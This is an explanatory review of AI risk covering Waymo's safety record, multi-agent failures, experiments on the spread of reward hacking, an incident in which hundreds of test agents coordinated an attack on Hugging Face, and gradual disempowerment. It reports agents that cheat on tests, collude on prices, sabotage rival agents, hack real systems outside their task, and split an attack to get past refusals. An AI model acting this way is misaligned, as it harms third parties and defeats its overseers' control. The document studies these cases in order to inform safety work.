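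All these studies measure mistakes in answering questions. They don't show whether models from different companies would take the same dangerous action. Models making the same mistake about a legal rule is only weak evidence that they share a tendency to sabotage.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's driverless taxis probably provide the best measurements of how safely an AI acts in the physical world at scale. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, the taxis had about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58.

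These are the company's own calculations, and they involve some judgement. For example, about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%. The exact figure is uncertain, but the cars are clearly safer than the average driver on the streets where the two have been compared.

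That comparison leaves out freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven freeway incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country.

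It was Waymo's second such pause of the year. The company had stopped freeway trips in May after similar incidents, made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars kept driving into construction zones. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that drove into closed lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had fixed one fault with new software but was still working on the other.

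Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but Waymo's cars all share the same blind spot because they run the same software. The shared software also means that one repair, or one order to stay off freeways, can reach every car. The pauses contained the problem because one company controlled the fleet and passengers could take another route. A hospital or power grid that relied on a single AI system might have no alternative if that system had to be paused.

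### Why catastrophes leave no such record

Human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so a large fleet soon produces enough data for a comparison. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and police records show how often people crash on the same streets. American regulators require companies like Waymo to report even minor collisions, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

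Even so, software changes make the record less informative. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a completely new version of the software would have to drive about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without a serious crash to show that it was safer. Waymo's fleet can drive that far, but it would have to do so again after every major change.

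Catastrophes are far too rare for this approach. To show from experience alone that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1%, a society would need about 300 years without one, using much the same AI in much the same way. Four years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%. There is also no human record to compare with, and no obvious unit of exposure, since a session spent on a recipe hardly counts the same as one spent running a chemical plant.

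Data on smaller incidents can fill part of the gap. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, and to set up a database for voluntary, anonymous reports like the one NASA runs for aviation. More reports would help show which barriers fail and how often.

A count of small failures predicts large ones only if both have the same causes. The number of agents that fail separately each day does not help predict the next faulty update. Incidents that affect a whole fleet are better evidence, even if they do no harm, because they expose a weakness that every copy has. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways because of incidents that had injured nobody.

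## How agents change one another's behaviour

Agents can fail together because they are copies of one model and share a flaw, or because they read one another's work and compete for the same resources. A developer who tests each agent alone will miss the second kind of failure, since it depends on what the other agents do.

### Why tests of single agents are not enough

A group of agents can do something that every member would refuse to do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other copies of Claude. Each copy might have refused to carry out a cyberattack, but none received a request that looked like one.

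Researchers distinguish three ways groups of agents go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. In conflict, agents with incompatible goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or work independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that produced all three.

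Anthropic studied miscoordination by having agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but it jams the queue if all the agents do it.

The conflict experiment was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. Although nothing in their instructions was hostile, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs and disguised their own code as a rival's. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes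 only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

To test for collusion, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

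Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose four sellers charge 15 for something that costs them 10. If one cuts its price to 14, it briefly wins every customer, but the others then match the new price and all four are left with a smaller margin. A seller that expects this has no reason to cut. Copies of one model may be especially good at predicting each other, so agents from different companies might collude less.

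The taxonomy also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic and Anderson. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) constructed the electricity market scenario in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to study possible failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others need to know | Groups of agents chose the worse of two options because members did not share or insist on facts that only they had |
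| Network effects | The links between agents determine how far a change travels | A way of cheating spreads through shared code |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers favour agents that win | After training to resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated business contest |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions | Trading agents in an electricity market follow each other and make prices swing |
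| Commitment problems | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | Agents in a repeated game could talk to each other, but all stopped cooperating at the same time |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents divide up an attack that none could complete alone |
| Multi-agent security | A system of many agents gives attackers new openings | Hackers spread an attack over many copies of Claude |

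### Cheating that spreads through shared work

The best evidence that agents change one another's behaviour concerns reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with 20,111 agents and six models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and predictions beforehand so that nobody could quietly change the question to suit the results.

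Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. For example, a test might pass an adding program only if it answered 5 when given 2 and 2, so every correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

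Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were given this sentence, while agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

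Once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. About 80% of all the agents in the study ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models reacted to accepted cheats in the same direction but not always as strongly:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
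| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

An accepted cheat might spread because other agents treat the acceptance as permission, or because they learn how to cheat from the code. Vaid found support for both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was unchanged. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Even a reviewer that catches nearly every cheat can fail to stop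 the spread if other agents can still read the rejected code. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would help.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record. This suggests that starting a new agent for each task would remove most of the effect.

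Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet label the cheat, compared with 82% if it already labelled the cheat as accepted. In the unlabelled case, repeating the warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

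Each of these tasks was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments show that agents readily copy a cheat once one exists, but they are weaker evidence of how often cheats appear in ordinary use.

### When a habit keeps spreading

An epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average, and the same is true of a habit among agents. Let R be the average number of agents that take up a habit because of each agent that has it. If the habit is cheating and R is 2, one cheater leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and 1,024 at the tenth step. If R is 0.5, one cheater leads to only one more in total (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on).

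A modest safeguard can therefore make a large difference if it moves R from just above one to just below it. Sharing code more widely raises R. If 200 agents read a cheater's code, R reaches one when only one of them copies it.

Vaid tested how cheating spreads in 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

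The 44% is not the chance that one cheater converts one neighbour, because an agent may have had several cheating neighbours. Suppose each of them independently had the same chance t of converting it. As with a model's failures over many uses, an agent with k cheating neighbours would then cheat with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ. The same 44% fits very different values of R. The last column below is for one round and a cheater with six honest neighbours:

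| Cheating neighbours per exposed agent | Chance of conversion by each one (t) | New cheaters per cheater (6 × t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 17.6% | 1.06 |
| 6 | 9.2% | 0.55 |

Some agents also cheated without copying anyone. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so the 11% that cheated were about 21 agents, and at most six of those had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Most of the others probably worked out the cheat themselves, perhaps after seeing honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

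Vaid does not estimate R, and no single value would describe these networks. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a habit spreads seems to depend at least as much on the task as on how the agents are connected.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a program to break into, a particular flaw to use and a secret code to retrieve as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's creators had not meant any of the tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into with the intended flaw.

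From 8 July, agents found a shared space where they could leave messages for one another. Most of them had been stuck on impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

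The agents were interested in Hugging Face only because they hoped its systems held clues about how their test answers would be checked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the test's secret codes without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

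On 11 July one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files. Among agents on the message board, the share taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Early the next morning a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

METR had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

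| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they thought it would help them pass the test. Loyalty to the group appears less often in these labels, which the investigators did not check closely, but it influenced much of the other work. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some gave up their chance of passing to run an experiment for the group, and others pressured them to do it. One reluctant agent appears to have agreed after another argued that the result would "save hundreds".

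The agents also developed a hierarchy. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames this deference partly on how it trains agents, which teaches them to work under a coordinating agent. If that is right, a skill that developers teach to make agents more useful also made the attack easier to organise.

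METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did, though one refused to take part and another held back from the most damaging steps. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the others or stop them. Agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the message board, so the 90% figure would probably be lower for agents chosen at random.

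The investigators had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI assistants built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These assistants made mistakes, and about 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. METR saw no sign that its assistants had lied but is not confident that it would have noticed. The number of agents involved and the order of events are therefore more certain than the explanations of those agents' motives.

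### Whether "rogue" is the right word

A sceptic can object that the agents many people call rogue were badly contained software, and that calling them rogue shifts the blame from a company to its product. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. It gave them hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and failed to keep them apart. A program that searches for ways to score points will sometimes find one its owner forgot to block. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security engineering, and talk of rebellion distracts from it.

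This is largely right about responsibility and about what to fix first. Better isolation would have kept the agents apart, and working monitors might have caught the attack early. But poor containment explains only how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why nearly all of those on the message board did so, even though they often recognised in their reasoning that nobody had asked them to. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American security institute IST, makes a similar point about this incident and two others that summer. It places all three at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control because the models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

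The sceptic's remedy also requires containment to work almost every time, but more than one company has had lapses. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during testing, and that the company discovered them only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discloses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

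In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic stresses that each involved a single copy of Claude that never tried to coordinate with others. But Anderson describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate. Unplanned cooperation is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". That description fits whether the agents were pursuing a lasting goal or following a habit learned in training, because breaking into another company's systems to pass a test does the same damage either way. The cause matters more for predicting what agents will do. A habit that appears only in certain situations may be absent from most tests, and then appear in many agents at once when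 they all meet the same situation.

### General ability from many lesser agents

Safety tests usually examine one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that such tests could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The paper suggests that general ability might first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, an agent that is good at reading scientific papers could hire another to run simulations and a third to order laboratory supplies. The paper calls such a group a patchwork AGI.

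If agents came to act together as a combined system, no developer would have decided to build or release that system, and nobody would have tested it. Limits on what any single model may do would not apply to it. The agents might belong to dozens of companies, in which case no one could switch off the whole group.

Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can do more than individual agents. METR concludes that the agents in July reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For instance, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer. Agents on the message board arranged for the others to receive information after they themselves had stopped. But METR never saw them achieve their main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

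Anthropic compared groups and individuals more directly by having 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. But around half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computation. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the group helped mainly by looking in different places.

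Groups of agents do worse when the work is harder to divide. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts needed to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. In another experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, and every game was bad.

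These results only partly support the patchwork idea. Combining many weaker agents does not automatically produce a strong one, and in the test with scattered facts the group did well only when its members were highly capable. But coordination is improving with newer models, so the poor results of older ones may soon be of little use for judging what groups can do.

Groups may also develop bigger goals than their members had. Anderson argues that an agent with a modest goal can often succeed alone, while one with an ambitious goal has to recruit others. Ambitious goals would then be more common in groups than among single agents. Anderson admits that the evidence from July is mixed, because the agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test.

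### Rules for an economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving AI agents institutions like those human societies use to deal with strangers who may be dishonest. Agents would trade in markets partly sealed off from the human economy, under rules that people set and audit. The rules would include verified identities, legal liability, limits on transactions and circuit breakers, which stop activity automatically when it passes a threshold. Nobody has tested the full proposal on a large population of agents, but other experiments and incidents give some evidence about its parts.

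Identifying agents lets people trace a harmful act to whoever is responsible, and lets agents avoid partners that have cheated before. Anthropic points out that agents currently have no reputation to lose. An owner can also copy an agent or start a new one with almost no effort, so a bad record has little effect unless it follows the owner. Identity can also help misbehaving agents. During the July incident, the agents invented a system of digital signatures after one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. The system helped them coordinate, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

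Fines don't deter a program, so liability has to work through the people and companies that own agents. It gives them a reason to test groups of agents and to buy insurance. Liability is easiest to apply when one owner's agent causes the harm, such as by deleting a database. It is much harder to apply when the harm comes from interactions among many owners' agents. In the pricing experiment without private channels, for example, the agents made no agreements with one another. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, and a shop that matches a rival's published price usually breaks no law. A regulator would probably have to monitor prices and change the rules of the market instead of looking for a guilty party.

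Limits on transactions suit problems such as the jammed queue. A program that requests a slot 30 times a second makes about 2.6 million requests a day (30 × 86,400). A limit of one request a minute would reduce that to 1,440. Anyone could get round this by running a thousand agents, so the limit would have to apply to each owner, which again requires reliable identities. Anthropic did not test such a limit.

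Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for longer, suspending trading after a steep fall, with mixed results. China dropped its system in January 2016 after it closed the market twice in four days, because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. In July 2026, activity on the agents' message board fell sharply after so many of them stopped running at once. This suggests that a mass shutdown can work, at least when one company runs every agent. In an open market, someone would need the authority to stop other people's agents and would have to use it within hours.

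Vaid's experiments, which tested ways of controlling the information that agents share, provide the most direct evidence for any remedy. Early warnings worked well, and reversing an acceptance helped somewhat. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from gaining approval. A company can do this within its own systems without waiting for new laws or markets, but it lacks that control over what its agents read elsewhere.

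Agents sometimes also create their own institutions. In several runs of Anthropic's programming conflict, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest version of the program win. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others accepted the result. This ended the conflict peacefully, but it meant the agents had agreed among themselves to abandon the instructions of two of their three users.

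## Gradual loss of human control without attack or malfunction

People could lose influence over their society even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and individuals could each hand work and decisions to AI for sensible reasons until, without anyone planning it, people as a whole can no longer steer the economy, the state or their culture.

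*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and well off, and still hold elections.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they work badly if they neglect people too much.

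The economy depends on people as both workers and customers. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because the customer is paid for other work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. States depend on people too, because they need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers who obey orders. Cultures also depend on people, since a movement that tells its followers to stop working or eating soon loses them. Even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which left those people some influence.

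The next premise is that AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. AI may come to do the rest too. Workers who lose one job would then have no better one to move to, and wages would no longer be people's main source of income.

Competition pushes everyone to hand more work and decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Companies can also copy an AI in minutes, while a new employee needs years of training and comes with payroll taxes and safety rules. Expectations about what AI will soon do speed this up. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer will learn languages, and businesses will then need AI translators because they can't find human ones.

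AI could also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company whose app earns money from attention already has a reason to make it addictive, and AI can make the app more addictive. Finally, those with influence over one system can use that influence to shape the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes laws against replacing workers less likely.

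Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy became twenty times larger while people's total income doubled, their share would fall from 100% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first outcome could lead to the second, and growth statistics would look excellent until then.

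### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

One of the paper's examples is a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little reason to represent its citizens. The stages below expand on this example by describing how it might happen in an invented country. In them, "taxes on people" means taxes on people's wages and purchases.

| Taxes on people, as a share of revenue | What changes | What people would notice |
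|---|---|---|
| 80% | Companies replace office staff with AI | Strong growth and fewer jobs for graduates |
| 50% | Taxes on AI firms pay for generous benefits | Popular budgets, and ministers who consult AI firms about most new laws |
| 25% | AI runs much of the civil service, police and army | Better public services, and a general strike that barely disrupts them |
| 10% | AI firms threaten to leave whenever a party proposes to restrict them | Elections in which every serious party has the same AI policy |
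| 5% | The state cannot operate without the firms' systems | A newly elected government that promises to reverse course and then finds that it can't |

Most of the early signs are good news, and each step has a reasonable justification. The failed strike is probably the clearest warning. It would show that workers have lost their leverage while they could still use their votes to obtain shares in the AI firms or stronger constitutional rights. By the last stage, the law may be unchanged, but elections no longer decide much.

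The link between tax and representation may be weaker than this chain assumes. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, does not consider it crucial. States funded by oil are the closest real comparison. Many of them treat their citizens badly, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even an oil state needs people to serve as police officers and soldiers, and ending that need could matter more than ending the need for tax revenue.

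### How this differs from a coup

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Past coups needed thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some failed because those people refused. An army of machines that obeyed one person would remove that obstacle. Such a coup would still have plotters to investigate and would usually break a law, whereas gradual disempowerment may involve no plot or crime.

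In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes a third possibility between the two. The owners of AI companies and the officials who run the state could end up with nearly all the power because everyone else's work has lost its value. Letting markets take their course would be enough, even if they did not seek this power.

Davidson finds this version much more convincing than one in which all of humanity loses control. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and he doubts they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. He guesses that total disempowerment in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The difference between the two versions matters less to most citizens, who would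 lose their influence in both.

### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of how people defer to AI. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for three kinds of harm. An AI can distort a person's picture of reality, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them. It can replace the person's value judgements with its own, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". Or it can take over decisions that depend on the person's values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

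The ratings mostly measure potential, or whether a conversation could have had this effect. The most common severe kind was reality distortion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported a rate of one in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

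If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is 76,000. However, Anthropic describes AI's influence on such personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The same kind of feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. This finding suggests that customers will not reliably choose the AI that protects their independence. Conversations with this potential also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in which users give feedback could explain it.

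This is good evidence that some people let AI judge and act for them in private life, but only weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, even though two of the study's four authors also worked on the 2025 paper. The study rated single conversations, so it could not show whether anyone lost influence over an employer or a government. The rates of moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and below 1% for software development. But people hand over the most work in programming. A programmer who lets Claude write everything does not count as disempowered under the study's definition, although this is the replacement of labour that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

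Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection between deference to AI and gradual loss of human control. Teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI works on its own. If the people in those teams defer heavily to the AI, the work may reflect human values less, even while people nominally do it.

### Delegation at work

Evidence from workplaces is thinner. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Both figures are self-reported by employees of the company that sells Claude, so they may indicate how other offices will use AI but not how they use it now.

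A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found employees in more than 20 companies moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The article describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future and "not a measured outcome". A supervisor can have more influence than before, or hardly any if the job consists of approving whatever the AI proposes, so job titles are not enough to tell whether employees have lost influence.

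People also show signs of deferring to AI in how they think and choose. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that specialists see "cognitive surrender" among users, especially students, who let an AI replace their own thinking. The computational social scientist Sandra Matz thinks that AI nudges people towards conventional choices (CBS News, *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, 2026). Either habit could narrow a culture, but people can still vote out a government even if their tastes become more conventional.

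Labour's share of national income may be the most useful statistic, because it will fall towards zero if the argument is right. It had barely changed when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. So far, therefore, the evidence shows that people delegate to AI and sometimes defer to it too much, but it doesn't show that institutions have stopped answering to people.

### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

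Davidson expects that people with truthful, highly capable assistants would learn that they were losing control and act on the warning. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few states and companies lead in AI, so coordination might not be too hard. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which humanity fails to notice that it is losing control.

But a warning does not remove the pressure to compete. A company warned by an AI that everyone is delegating too much will still lose customers if it alone stops. Warnings also work only if people want to hear the truth, and the thumbs-up data suggest they may not. An AI that never tells its developer or user anything unwelcome can still be aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what they want.

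Davidson uses this reply to build a stronger version of the original argument. In his scenario, about 20 companies lead in AI and hundreds of others adapt their models. Many customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, because otherwise they would have to admit that they are giving away their future. Those who insist on truthful AI tend to deploy less of it, so they fall behind. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected.

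He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs would be researching alignment. If they are fairly well aligned, they should make their successors better aligned. If they are not, the world faces the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Gradual disempowerment would then require either AI whose alignment falls in a narrow range between these two cases or a society that could build truthful AI and chooses not to.

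### Do owners and voters keep their power?

AI may end human wages, but people would still own capital. Davidson points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to these owners. Even if AI did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and pass the proceeds on to people. Competition rewards owners for letting AI make money without supervision, but gives them no reason to let the AI keep it. Kulveit and colleagues give a much stronger explanation of why workers would lose income than of why AI would gain it.

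Legal ownership helps less if owners can't understand or redirect what AI does with their property. Most people own little beyond a home and a pension, so they would depend on the state to share the income. Ownership therefore protects large shareholders better than ordinary voters, which is why Davidson expects power to become concentrated instead of leaving human hands.

He adds that handing decisions to a competent, well-meaning AI could be good, just as patients benefit from letting surgeons operate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Whether this is safe depends largely on whether people can take the decisions back. Unlike a patient who can change surgeons, the voters in the last row of the table above can't change the systems that run their state.

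### Would people push back?

Earlier automation did not make governments less accountable. People left farms and factories for other work, and many gained rights as they did so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those workers kept their leverage because employers and armies still needed them. This reply depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all mental work. If some essential work still requires people, those who do it can strike.

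In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and resist, and governments change course. A society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition would be very unusual. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI companies' wealth to weaken it.

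Resistance would probably work best early, while strikes still cause economic damage, and it might be violent. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval even before the technology arrives. So if this criticism is right, quiet disempowerment is less likely, but the future may not be much safer.

Kulveit and colleagues also do not name a date or a level of delegation beyond which recovery becomes impossible, so no present statistic could refute their argument. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked in a comment for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Davidson concludes from the slow pace that most work on the problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have stronger AI to help them.

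Waiting is risky if the loss of control is hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink in steps too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Waiting makes sense only if someone is measuring the change, which hardly anyone does at present.

### Why testing one model cannot detect this

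Suppose a finance ministry tests an AI that drafts budgets. The drafts are accurate, lawful and fair, and the AI never deceives anyone. Because it passes every test, the ministry gives it more of the work. If delegation itself is the danger, better test results can increase the risk.

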